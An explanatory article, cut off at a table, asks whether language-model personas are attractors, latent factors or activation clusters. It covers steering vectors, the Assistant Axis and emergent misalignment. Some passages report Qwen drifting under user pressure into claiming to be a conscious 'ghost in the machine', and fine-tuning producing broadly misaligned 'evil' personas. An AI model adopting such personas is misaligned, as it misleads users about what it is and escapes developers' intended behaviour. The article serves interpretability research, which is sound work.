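# Is a Persona in a Language Model an Attractor, a Latent Factor or a Cluster in Activation Space?

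## What is a persona in a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat products built on these networks usually respond in the character of a polite, knowledgeable AI helper. Researchers call such a character a persona, meaning a stable, recognisable profile of traits, values and manner expressed in a model's outputs. The default helper persona is called the Assistant. The same network can also produce other personas, sometimes without anyone asking for one.

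Qwen 3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, normally identifies itself as a large language model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran a long conversation in which a simulated user pressed Qwen about its consciousness. Qwen hedged in its early replies but later assured the user that they were "touching the edges of something real". In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) gave the same model a conversation of this kind, then asked it ten times who it was. All ten answers contained the phrase "ghost in the machine". Only the preceding text, and the numbers that the network computes from it, had changed, since nobody had retrained the network or told it to play a ghost.

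### From text prediction to the Assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) formally defines the model as a conditional probability distribution P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of every candidate for the next token, given the n tokens before it. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

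Pre-training gives the network this ability. An algorithm adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers, to reduce the error of its predictions on a vast body of text. The resulting base model has no default persona. It continues a physician's letter as a physician would and a pamphlet as a pamphleteer would, because the kind of author helps to predict the next word. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives an example. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of such questions are common on the web. If the prompt looks like a script with a user and an assistant, the most likely continuation is an answer, and the Assistant began as a character in this kind of script.

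Post-training makes the persona permanent, or nearly permanent. Developers first train the model on sample conversations (supervised fine-tuning), then use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more likely. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to rank replies.

Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. It does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, giving W + BA. Even an adapter this small can cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code.

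### What happens inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds that update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

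Attention moves information between tokens. At every layer, it computes a key and a value for each token. The key works as an index entry, and the value holds the content. The network computes a query for a later token, compares it with the stored keys, and copies in the values in proportion to the match. Software keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. By Beckmann and Butlin's count, the prediction at token 101 in Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers.

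Beckmann and Butlin used the cache to test where the ghost persona was stored. They left the transcript unchanged and shifted the stored keys and values in layers 32 to 47 towards the Assistant by roughly 15%, only at the positions of the model's own earlier replies. Qwen then called itself a "language model" in all ten answers. On twelve further questions about experience, morality and safety, a second model graded the answers from 0 (fully Assistant) to 9 (fully the conscious-machine persona), and the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1. The model therefore drew its persona partly from stored activations, rather than rebuilding it from the words alone at each reply. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it concerns one model and one kind of conversation.

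### Averages, directions and steering

"Towards the Assistant" has a precise meaning here. Researchers collect many responses that show some property and many that do not, record the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

v = (mean activation with the property) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging is meant to cancel what varies between questions and leave what the responses in each set share. The vector v is a direction in activation space. When v has length one, the inner product ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far an activation h lies along it. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation while the model runs, h → h + αv, where the size of α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way it goes. Beckmann and Butlin point out that fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter can become a permanent form of steering if the adapter learns to add a constant vector that lies along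 v.

Lu and colleagues applied the method to whole characters. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to oracle, and answer the same 240 questions under five different instructions per role. They used a judge model to discard responses that did not express the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role. To get the Assistant Axis, they subtracted the mean for the fully played roles from the mean for the default Assistant. Steering along this axis changes who appears to be speaking. For example, when Qwen was told that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered with its own name, but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

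Subtracting one average from another always produces a direction, whatever the shape of the data. Two tight, well-separated clusters of activations can have the same difference of averages as one long, continuous spread. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not how the activations are distributed or whether they would return to where they were after a push. *PersonaManifold* (2026) also starts from averages. It subtracts the activation for a neutral prompt from that for each of about 2,000 personas, and argues that the resulting points lie on a curved surface, which no single straight line would describe well.

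### Persona, role, trait and model

A role is a character that somebody asks the model to play. If a user asks for a pirate, the reply may be full of nautical oaths while the Assistant's dispositions stay in place, including its refusal to help with fraud. Beckmann and Butlin cite an Assistant that still refuses harmful requests when playing Voldemort, whereas a model in which researchers had induced Voldemort more deeply does not. Only the second model has changed persona, although the manner is similar in both cases.

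A trait is narrower than either. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is one trait, and a persona combines many. The term "persona vector" blurs this distinction, because in the research literature such a vector typically measures a single trait. The model is the network with its weights, which stay fixed throughout a conversation. Qwen's weights were the same before and after the ghost appeared, so a persona cannot simply be the model.

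### From simulators to persona representations

The idea that a language model is separate from its characters took hold in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* dates the essay *Simulators*, by the writer known as Janus, to September of that year, just before ChatGPT. Janus argued that GPT is a simulator and that the characters in its text are simulacra, which GPT produces and which may have goals that it lacks. Janus also argued that the older categories of AI (agents pursuing goals, genies obeying orders, oracles answering questions) did not fit GPT.

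*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested a related idea on an invented encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and some believed both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of the articles without labelling who wrote them. A linear classifier could identify the kind of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth proposition. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind. Averaging and a linear readout both worked even though the hidden cause, the kind of author, was discrete by design. Success with a direction is therefore weak evidence that the underlying variable is continuous.

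Shanahan and colleagues added that a model need not settle on one character, and compared this to a game of twenty questions. A chatbot playing the game has usually not selected an object, even after generating a reply that it has. If the player regenerates the final answer, a different object may appear that fits all the earlier replies equally well. They argued that many characters likewise remain possible in a dialogue, and that the range narrows as the text accumulates. They explicitly took no position on whether the network represents these characters internally.

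Anthropic has recently developed the simulator idea into a "persona selection model", and persona vectors and the Assistant Axis are candidates for the internal representation of a persona. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) questions the form of those candidates. It hypothesizes that a persona prompt rotates and rearranges the model's representations of words in general. If so, a single vector would capture only part of the change.

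### Three descriptions and what hangs on them

Three descriptions of a persona are in circulation.

- **Attractor.** A persona is a state towards which the system moves from nearby starting points and to which it returns after a small disturbance. If the Assistant is an attractor, a model knocked slightly out of character should recover without help.
- **Latent factor.** A persona is an unobserved quantity that makes many behaviours change together, so that one shift alters medical advice and political opinions alike. The quantity may be a position on a continuous scale, or it may be a discrete identity that the model infers from the text.
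- **Cluster.** A persona is a dense group of similar activations, with a sparsely occupied region between it and other groups. Activations from the Assistant and from a villain would form two clumps with little in between.

Authors often switch between these descriptions. Lu and colleagues measure personas along a straight axis, write of a "region" of persona space, find an "Assistant attractor" in one conversation, and concede that the assumption of a linear direction is "likely flawed". Beckmann and Butlin treat stable regions and basins of attraction as one hypothesis. The descriptions can all be true of the same persona, but none of them implies the others. For example, activations may form a distinct cluster even if those that leave it have no tendency to return.

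Suppose a developer wants to remove a malicious persona from a chat model. If the persona is an attractor, a brief, weak correction will wear off, so the developer must either push the system out of the basin or retrain the network to eliminate the basin. If the persona is a position on a continuous scale, the developer can make it gradually milder without having to cross a boundary, and it will last only as long as something in the text or the weights holds it there. If it is a discrete inferred identity, it should change once the text contains enough evidence for another character. If personas form clusters, a detector could separate them at the nearly empty region between them. The clusters wouldn't indicate whether the persona will persist, because they show only where activations lie, not how they move.

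### Is "persona" the right unit?

All three descriptions assume that personas are worth describing. One reason to doubt this is that persona effects may be too tied to particular wordings. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute of a prompted persona at a time, such as its tolerance for risk, and measured the shift in the model's odds between two answers. They tested 57 attributes in seven pairs of small open models, where each pair was the same model before and after further training. They then fitted multipliers for how much the training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

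In one pair, OLMo-3, these multipliers clearly improved predictions on new questions over a single multiplier for everything. But multipliers taken from another pair and only rescaled did worse than the single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. When the wording of the questions changed, refitting the multipliers worked better than reusing the old ones in all six pairs tested. *Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) likewise reports instability when models answer multiple-choice questions in a persona.

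This failure is evidence against assuming that every persona prompt corresponds to something stable in the model. It is weaker evidence against assuming this of the Assistant or the personas of emergent misalignment, because Zhou and colleagues tested prompted attributes, which are closer to roles. The failure was also not general, since the multipliers often stayed useful when only the examples in the prompt or the country changed.

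The other doubt is whether something besides the persona drives behaviour. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* contrasts two views. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, an alien process operates behind the persona's friendly mask. In the "operating system" view, all decisions run through the persona. The paper places current models somewhere between the two. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that persona theory is already incomplete and will remain so for future systems. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether models will stay persona-like as developers use more reinforcement learning, and how anyone could tell if they did not.

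Evidence could settle much of this. If the persona account is right, a persona measured on one set of prompts should predict behaviour under other wordings and in other tasks, and do so better than a simple baseline fitted to the new setting. Changing the persona inside the network should change those behaviours together. Knowing the persona should also leave little systematic behaviour unexplained, even after long reinforcement learning on practical tasks. This last test is the hardest for the persona account, and the Assistant Axis experiments do not cover it, because Lu and colleagues used models that had no reasoning training or, in Qwen's case, had the reasoning mode switched off.

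## What do the three models claim, and what would tell them apart?

Lu and colleagues track a conversation by giving each reply one number, its position along the Assistant Axis. If the number falls, the system may be moving from one resting state to another, a latent factor may be changing its value, or the activations may be crossing from one cluster to another. The number alone can't distinguish these explanations, so choosing between them requires knowing exactly what each model claims and which observations it rules out.

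### Attractors

An attractor belongs to a dynamical system, which is a state together with a rule that updates it. Write the state at step t as sₜ and the rule as a map F, so that sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ). A set of states A is an attractor if it meets two conditions. It must be invariant, F(A) = A, so that a system inside A stays inside. It must also attract, which means that the system approaches A from every starting point in some region around it. The basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which this happens:

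B(A) = { s : the distance from Fⁿ(s) to A tends to 0 as n grows }

Here Fⁿ(s) is the state after n updates.

A state can be invariant without being an attractor. Under the rule sₜ₊₁ = sₜ, every state is invariant and none attracts, so a push of 1 still displaces the state by 1 a thousand steps later. Under sₜ₊₁ = 0.8sₜ, the displacement shrinks to 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and about 0.11 after ten. The two systems look equally stable until something disturbs them. A persona that lasts through a long conversation could therefore follow either rule, unless something in the conversation pushed against it.

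An attractor can contain many states. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) studies Lenia, a simulated world in which some patterns maintain themselves like simple creatures. A creature can move and turn without falling apart, so its attractor is a family of states in which position and heading vary freely. Similarly, the Assistant can discuss tax law or poetry and remain the Assistant, so a change of topic should not count as leaving the attractor. The study also notes that any one type of disturbance tests only part of the basin, so a persona that survives pushes along the Assistant Axis may still change under a push in another direction.

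Token sampling is random, so for a language model "return" means that the state moves back towards A on average. *Tipping the Balance* uses the analogy of a ball that sits in one of two valleys and receives random kicks. The ball usually rolls back to the bottom, but a run of kicks in the same direction can carry it over the hill. A persona of this kind would be stable for a while but not permanent.

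### Layers, tokens and training steps

The update rule needs a clock, and authors who write about personas use three different ones.

The shortest runs through the layers while the network processes a single token. Layer ℓ turns the residual stream hₗ into hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ, context). Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. The process also stops after the last layer, so a definition that lets n grow without limit does not strictly apply. Researchers can still test for contraction by disturbing the stream at one layer and checking whether the disturbed and undisturbed versions move closer together in later layers. However, the stream's norm can grow as layers add to it, and a disturbance of constant size then shrinks relative to the stream even though no layer has counteracted it.

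Tokens and conversational turns provide the second clock. The same weights process every token, so the rule is fixed, but the state has to include the transcript and the stored keys and values, because later computation can read them. The transcript only grows, so the full state never returns to an earlier value, though a summary of it can, such as the average position of a reply on the Assistant Axis. The current value of a summary does not always determine its later values. Two conversations can have the same position on the axis and then develop differently because their earlier text differs.

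In training, the state is the set of weights θ, and the update rule is roughly θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇L(θₖ), where L measures the error on the training data and η is the step size. A persona would be an attractor of training if training led to it from many different starting weights. Because L depends on the data, changing the data changes the rule. If a model learns a villainous persona from bad medical advice and loses it after training on good advice, the rule changed between the two stages, so the loss of the persona is not evidence that the model fell back into a basin of attraction.

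*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) conflates change across tokens with change across layers. It defines a map from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the same layer one token later, and it posits one basin for correct answers and another for hallucinated ones. It then attributes the absorption of single disturbances to "the restoring dynamics of subsequent layers", a process that runs across layers rather than tokens. A single vector also cannot serve as the map's state, because the activation at the next token depends on the keys and values of all earlier tokens as well.

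Beckmann and Butlin argue similarly for an "evil" basin. They cite evidence that models fine-tuned on quite different bad data end up with similar misalignment directions, and that a conversation which has become "evil" is hard to steer back. They take the first finding as a sign that models tend to reach an attractor, and the second as a sign that they tend to stay in that same attractor. But the first finding concerns weights during training, and the second concerns a conversation in which the weights do not change, so either could be true without the other.

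### Latent factors

The continuous form of a latent factor is a linear equation for the activation:

h = μ + Λz + ε

The vector h may have thousands of entries, and μ is its mean. The vector z holds a few unobserved factors, perhaps one for how Assistant-like the speaker is. The loadings in the matrix Λ specify how strongly each factor affects each entry of h, and ε is noise. If the factors are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix of h is ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ contains the noise variances. *Overfactoring in rating scale data* sets out this decomposition for questionnaires.

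Psychologists have used factor models since Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in 1904. The central assumption is that the factors account for all the covariation among the observed variables, so these variables are independent among cases with the same factor values (Lubke and Neale, 2006, *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*). This is a strong claim to make about a persona. If harmful medical advice and extreme political opinions rise together because of one factor, then among conversations with the same value of that factor, the medical advice should no longer help to predict the opinions.

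The equation constrains the space of factors more than the axes within it. For any rotation R, the loadings ΛR give the same covariance as Λ, because (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. An analyst can therefore rotate "helpful" and "formal" into two other axes that fit equally well. To choose between the two pairs, the analyst needs another reason, for instance that steering along an axis from one pair changes behaviour more cleanly.

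In the discrete form, the hidden quantity is the identity of the character. The network's prediction is then an average over personas c, weighted by how probable each one is given the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | c, text) × P(c | text), summed over c

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use an equation of this type, with "concepts" in the place of personas. For two candidates, say a villain and the Assistant, Bayes' rule gives

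log odds after the text = log odds before the text + log [ P(text | villain) / P(text | Assistant) ]

The ratio in brackets is the weight of the evidence. Neither equation contains a tendency to return. If the evidence continues to favour the villain, so does the prediction, and if the evidence stops, the odds stay where they are.

### Clusters

The third description is a claim about where activations lie. Suppose K groups make up the data, and group k contributes a share πₖ and has density fₖ. The overall density is a mixture,

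p(h) = π₁f₁(h) + π₂f₂(h) + … + π_K f_K(h)

A mixture does not always form separate clusters, because its groups may overlap so much that no gap remains. Two equally large normal groups with the same spread produce two humps only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Lubke and Neale simulated classes at separations of 1.5 and 3. At 1.5, two equal classes merge into a single hump, so they are not clusters even though the simulation created them as distinct classes, because no sparse region lies between them.

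The density also depends on the texts that a researcher collects. A set of prompts for wizards and accountants may leave a gap between them that prompts for wizardly accountants would fill, so anyone who claims that personas form clusters has to specify the population of prompts.

Statisticians count a mixture as a latent variable model too. *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) places Gaussian mixtures in the family of latent profile models, in which a categorical variable explains continuous measurements. In a mixture, each activation comes from exactly one group, and only the statistician is uncertain which. But in the inferred-persona description, the network itself computes the probabilities, so an activation may encode "70% Assistant, 30% villain" and lie between the positions it would occupy if the text clearly indicated one persona or the other.

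### Why a snapshot cannot decide

Two clusters and a single latent factor can produce the same variance in one coordinate of a network's activations. In one imaginary network, half of the activations are centered on +2 and half on −2, and each group has variance 0.25. The group means contribute a variance of 4, so the total is 4.25. In another network, a normal factor with variance 1 has a loading of 2, and the noise variance is 0.25. The total is 2² × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25.

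The match also holds in thousands of dimensions. If activations form two equal groups centered at μ + λ and μ − λ, with covariance Ψ within each group, their overall covariance matrix is λλᵀ + Ψ. The matrix is the same if a standard normal factor z instead moves the activation along λ, so that h = μ + λz + ε, where the noise ε has covariance Ψ. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, uses only this matrix, so it returns the same components, with the same share of variance for each, whether the data contain two clusters or none.

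The single factor and the two groups do produce distributions with different shapes. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for any normal distribution, including the single factor's. For the two groups it is 22.19/18.06 − 3, or about −1.77. A histogram along the first component would also show the two humps. Counting components misses this difference because it ignores how the data are distributed along them.

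However, kurtosis is not a general detector of clusters. A uniform distribution has an excess kurtosis of −1.2 but no clusters. Excess kurtosis also depends strongly on the relative sizes of the two groups. With 21% of the activations in one group and 79% in the other, it is almost exactly 0, as for a normal distribution, and only the skewness of the data reveals the groups. With 5% in one group, it is about +8.5. This matters for chat models because most of the data is likely to come from the Assistant persona and very little from a villain persona.

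Psychometricians, who study psychological measurement, have known the general result for decades. A model with K classes and a model with K − 1 continuous factors imply covariances of the same structure, a result Lubke and Neale credit to a 1987 book by David Bartholomew. This is because K group means, measured from their overall mean, span at most K − 1 dimensions. A population of six classes will therefore tend to yield a five-factor solution. Sometimes fewer factors suffice. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes simulated answers to ten questions by 200 respondents in four unordered classes, which a one-factor model fitted perfectly.

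Analyzing the full distribution can distinguish classes from factors better than analyzing the covariances alone. Lubke and Neale generated data from nine models with classes, factors or both, then fitted competing models to the raw data by maximum likelihood. Comparing the fits usually identified the right type of model, depending on how separated the classes were and how many cases each contained. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (Halpin, Dolan and colleagues, 2011) likewise found that the equivalence does not hold in estimation. When one normal factor had produced the data, a fitted two-class model underestimated the covariances. These tests assume that the analyst has the right distribution within each class, and nobody has established that activations are normal within a persona. So if a few principal components capture most of the variation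 between personas, that variation is low-dimensional, but it may or may not be continuous.

### Two wells make two humps, but not the reverse

Suppose that a better analysis does find a gap. An attractor may have produced it. Consider a state x that moves according to

dx = (x − x³)dt + √(2D) dW

The first term pulls the state towards +1 or −1, whichever is on the same side of 0. The second adds random noise of strength D. In the landscape picture, the height at x is V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2, with valleys at ±1 and a hilltop at 0. After a long time, the probability density at x is proportional to exp(−V(x)/D). The valleys are 1/4 lower than the hilltop, so the density at ±1 is e^(1/(4D)) times the density at 0. With D = 0.05 this ratio is about 148, and a histogram shows two well-separated clusters. With D = 1 it is only 1.28, and a modest sample would look like one broad cluster even though both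 attractors are still there.

Clusters can form without attractors. Suppose that each conversation opens with an instruction to be either a saint or a villain, and that the network copies this label into an activation, where it stays. The activations form two clusters only because the instructions differ. If we pushed an activation away from its cluster, it would not move back, as it would if the cluster were an attractor.

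Clusters can also arise when the input has no gap. *In search of noise-induced bimodality* (Kim and Sauro, 2012) discusses a population of genetically identical cells that split into two groups with different levels of an activated protein. A threshold was enough to explain the split. The cells received varying amounts of a signal, distributed in a single hump, and because they responded only above a threshold, their responses formed two humps. The observations did not fit the obvious explanation, positive feedback, which would have given each cell two stable states. In Kim and Sauro's simulations, a wider spread of input produced two humps and then three.

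The same thing happens with the S-shaped functions common in neural networks. If u is normal with variance 1, the distribution of tanh(ku) has two humps when k exceeds about 0.71. A network could thus turn a continuous range of prompts into two groups of activations, and an early layer might show one hump where a later layer shows two. Kim and Sauro also warn that just plotting data on a logarithmic axis can create a second hump.

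Biologists have separate words for the two properties. *Speed, Sensitivity, and Bistability in Auto-activating Signaling Circuits* calls a circuit bistable if its deterministic equations have two stable states, and bimodal if the long-run distribution of its noisy version has two peaks. The two properties often occur together, but *A Comparison of Deterministic and Stochastic Modeling Approaches for Biochemical Reaction Systems* finds that large random bursts can produce one without the other. Research on personas would benefit from the same distinction, because "region" and "basin" are easy to use as synonyms.

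### Five tests

Researchers can only tell the descriptions apart by intervening and observing the effects. The table lists what each description predicts for five tests. The latent factor has two columns because its continuous and discrete forms make different predictions.

| Test | Attractor | Continuous factor | Inferred identity | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the distribution | A hump for each attractor, if noise is weak and the data cover each basin | Follows the mix of prompts; no gap required | Bunched where the text is clear, spread out where it is ambiguous | Dense groups with a sparse region between them |
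| Graded steering | Little change, then a jump; the jump back comes at a different strength | Activations shift in proportion | S-curve in probability, straight line in log odds; same curve up and down | No prediction |
| Brief push, then release | Returns from inside the basin; settles elsewhere from outside it | No prediction without a rule for how z changes | Goes back to whatever the text supports | No prediction |
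| Same evidence in a different order | Can end in different personas | No prediction without a rule for how z changes | Same result, if the pieces of evidence are independent given the persona | No prediction |
| Different starting points, same later input | Same end within a basin, different ends across basins | Depends on how z changes | The starting odds matter less and less as evidence builds up | No prediction |

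The column for clusters is nearly empty because four of the five tests concern change, which the cluster model doesn't describe. The continuous factor can be tested over time only if somebody adds a rule for how z changes, and a rule that pulls z back to a fixed value would turn the factor into an attractor.

Graded steering gives the sharpest contrast, provided that the experimenter raises the strength and then lowers it again. Adding a constant push f to the two-well system changes the pull to x − x³ + f. A state in the left valley stays there until f exceeds 0.385, then jumps to the right. When f falls again, the state stays on the right until f drops below −0.385. Between these values, the state's position depends on its history, an effect called hysteresis. For an inferred identity, the odds depend only on the text and the current steering, so they are the same whether the experimenter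 reached that strength from above or below.

The order of evidence can also help distinguish the descriptions. If the two-well system starts at 0, balanced between the wells, a nudge of +0.5 makes it slide to +1. A later nudge of −0.5 takes it only to +0.5, and it slides back to +1. If the nudges are reversed, it ends at −1, so the first nudge determines where it ends. For an inferred identity, two equal and opposite pieces of evidence cancel in either order, because log odds add. Real text is messier, since an earlier remark can change the meaning of a later one, and a network may give recent text more weight. A stronger effect from recent evidence is therefore a poor sign of a basin. A lasting advantage for the first piece would be more suggestive.

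Some researchers look for a return in ordinary fluctuations rather than after a brief push. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) checked whether large divergences from a reference model tended to shrink by the next turn. A deliberate push gives stronger evidence, because an extreme value tends to be followed by a milder one even in independent random draws around a fixed average, where nothing carries over from one draw to the next.

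### Inference also produces thresholds

An abrupt change of character can come from crossing a basin boundary, but it can also come from steady Bayesian updating. Suppose a network applies Bayes' rule and starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the villain, and each new passage is ten times as likely to come from the villain as from the Assistant. The probability of the villain rises from 0.1% to 1% after one passage, then to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. Anyone watching the output would see almost nothing for two passages and then a sudden takeover, even though every passage moved the log odds by the same amount.

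Bigelow and colleagues found this pattern in a real model. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, up to 128 example answers in the manner of a psychopath, a moral nihilist or one of three other personas. At the same time they steered it with strength m along a vector for that persona. They then measured the probability that its next yes or no would match the persona, and fitted

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

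where N is the number of examples and b is the log odds at the start. The constant a sets the effect of steering. The constants γ and α set how fast the evidence accumulates, with diminishing returns. Predictions for steering strengths that the fit had not included correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. Behaviour changed abruptly as m or N increased, and the equation predicted where, although it contains no attractor. In effect, steering changed the starting odds and the examples supplied the evidence.

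A threshold in behaviour is therefore weak evidence for a basin, though it does not refute one either. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many prompts, used yes-or-no questions, and looked at a limited range of steering strengths, beyond which the relation broke down. They also began each measurement with a fresh prompt, so they could not have detected hysteresis. A better test would raise and then lower the steering strength over the tokens of one fixed text, and would plot log odds as well as probabilities. If the rising and falling curves differ, inference from the text cannot be the whole explanation.

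### A transcript can imitate a basin

The second confound is the transcript, which affects the test that seems most direct. Suppose a researcher steers a model towards a villain for one sentence, then stops, and the Assistant returns in the next reply. The persona would return even if nothing in the activations pulled it back into a basin, because the model still reads the transcript. If twenty earlier replies came from the Assistant and only one sentence came from the villain, the Assistant is much the likelier speaker of the next one. For the same reason, if the steering lasts long enough to fill the transcript with villainous replies, the villain may persist after it stops.

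In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed the output of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini back to it for 30 steps, inserted foreign text at one step, and clustered the results using text embeddings (vectors that represent the content of a text). When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of the runs left their original cluster after a 400-token insertion and were still outside it at the end. When the loop kept everything, the figure was about 50% at 400 tokens and 75 to 80% at 1,500. The language model was the same in both versions, but in the first, the inserted text had usually been dropped before the final measurement. Much of the basin's apparent strength therefore came from the rule for how much text the loop keeps.

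Kaplanski also ran pairs of loops without any insertion, and random sampling alone made them end in different clusters about 35% of the time. With an insertion, disagreement with the undisturbed loop levelled off near 67%, so the insertion accounted for only about 32 percentage points. Any test of return needs such a baseline. The experiment concerns the content of text, not personas. Its "basins" are also partly a product of the method, because Kaplanski found the clusters with k-means, which divides any data into a chosen number of groups. This does not weaken the comparison between the two memory rules.

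To remove the confound, a researcher has to separate the effect of the words from that of the stored activations. One way is to steer the model while feeding it a fixed reply, so that only the keys and values change. The researcher then stops steering and tracks the persona over more fixed text, before discarding the stored keys and values and having the model recompute them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin describe this last step, called pre-filling, as routine when a conversation moves between servers. It reproduces nearly the same activations if nobody has altered them, but here it would erase the effect of the steering. If the persona returns before pre-filling, something in the processing of the later tokens must have outweighed the altered keys and values. If it returns only afterward, the words brought it back.

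Their edit of the ghost conversation changed the persona without changing the words, which is half of this experiment. The other half would be to test whether the edited conversation drifts back to the ghost over later replies.

The choice of tokens at which the researcher measures the persona also matters. In another test on Qwen, Beckmann and Butlin held the model near the Assistant only while it wrote its own replies. Its activations while it read the user's messages were almost the same as in an unaltered conversation. They infer that the axis represents the user while the model reads those messages. If so, averaging over the whole transcript would mix measurements of the user and the model, and a shift in the user's tone could look like the model moving away from the Assistant or back towards it.

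Both confounds weaken the case for an Assistant basin. Beckmann and Butlin call a region a basin if the model tends to converge on it and resists leaving. They count the Assistant as one partly because Qwen left it only under conversational pressure. But a strong starting preference for the Assistant, combined with a transcript full of Assistant replies, would produce the same resistance.

### How all three can be true

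The descriptions can also be true at the same time, because they can apply to different levels of one system. For example, a network that infers which of two characters is speaking has to represent its current odds somewhere, and the results of Bigelow and colleagues suggest that a coordinate along a steering vector could do this. The network would then represent a discrete hidden identity with a continuous factor. Most real texts leave little doubt about the speaker, so most activations would lie near one end of the coordinate or the other and form clusters, even without attraction between layers.

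Attraction may still appear between turns. A model that samples its replies faithfully from its own predictive distribution gains no evidence from them on average, but a user may respond to a slightly mystical reply with a more mystical question. That question is new evidence, and it makes the next reply more mystical too. The model and user together could then have a stable mystical state and a stable businesslike one, although the model alone has neither.

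Psychiatry has a similar dispute about whether disorders are distinct kinds or extremes of a continuum. *Kinds versus continua* (Borsboom, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the two hypotheses are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and discusses models that are continuous for some individuals and categorical for others. It suggests studying the question with dynamical models, repeated measurements of the same individual, and experiments. Personas may well be just as mixed. The Assistant could have its own basin while the pirate, poet and editor personas are spread along a continuum.

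## Can personas be described by a few continuous directions?

If personas such as pirates, poets and editors lie along a continuum, a few coordinates should be enough to place each one. Researchers first looked for these coordinates by studying individual traits, then whole characters.

### How to extract a persona vector

The standard procedure comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows it for ten traits and describes each step. A capable language model reads a short description of a trait, such as nervousness, and writes five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model also writes 40 questions that should bring out the trait and a guide for scoring the answers.

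The model under study then answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average its activations over the tokens of each response, compute the difference between the two sets' means at every layer, and keep the vector that steers best. They use half of the questions to extract the vectors and the other half for testing.

Feng and colleagues steered the model with each vector and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the answers for that trait from 0 to 100. Nervousness averaged 7 at a strength of −1, 13 without steering, 46 at +1 and 97 at +2. Other traits rose much less. Self-interest went from 8 to 21 at +2, and dependability stayed at about 93, although a strength of −1 lowered it to 69. Feng and colleagues attribute both results to training, which discourages selfishness and has already made the model dependable.

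*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) looked for this pattern in 53 traits, using Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. It called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised it by no more than 10 points, and steerable if it started below 70 and steering raised it by at least 10. Qwen had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and one that was neither. The natural label partly reflects the scale, because a trait that starts at 95 can gain only 5 points. In Feng and colleagues' results, calmness stayed near 96 under positive steering but fell to 55 at −1, so the direction did affect a default trait.

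These results are consistent with a continuous factor, but they could also occur without one. The scores are averages over many answers, and an average can rise smoothly even if each answer switches abruptly at its own threshold. The carelessness score also went from 3 to 84 between strengths of 0 and +1, and four settings are too few to show whether it rose gradually or jumped.

### A map of 275 roles

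A persona combines many traits, so a harder test is whether a few directions can also describe whole characters. This can be tested with the vectors that Lu and colleagues extracted for 275 roles, using up to 1,200 responses per role. They separated the responses that fully played the role from those in which the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. A role with at least ten responses of each kind therefore had two vectors. They subtracted the overall mean and ran PCA on the vectors from the middle layer, then did the same for 240 traits.

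| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
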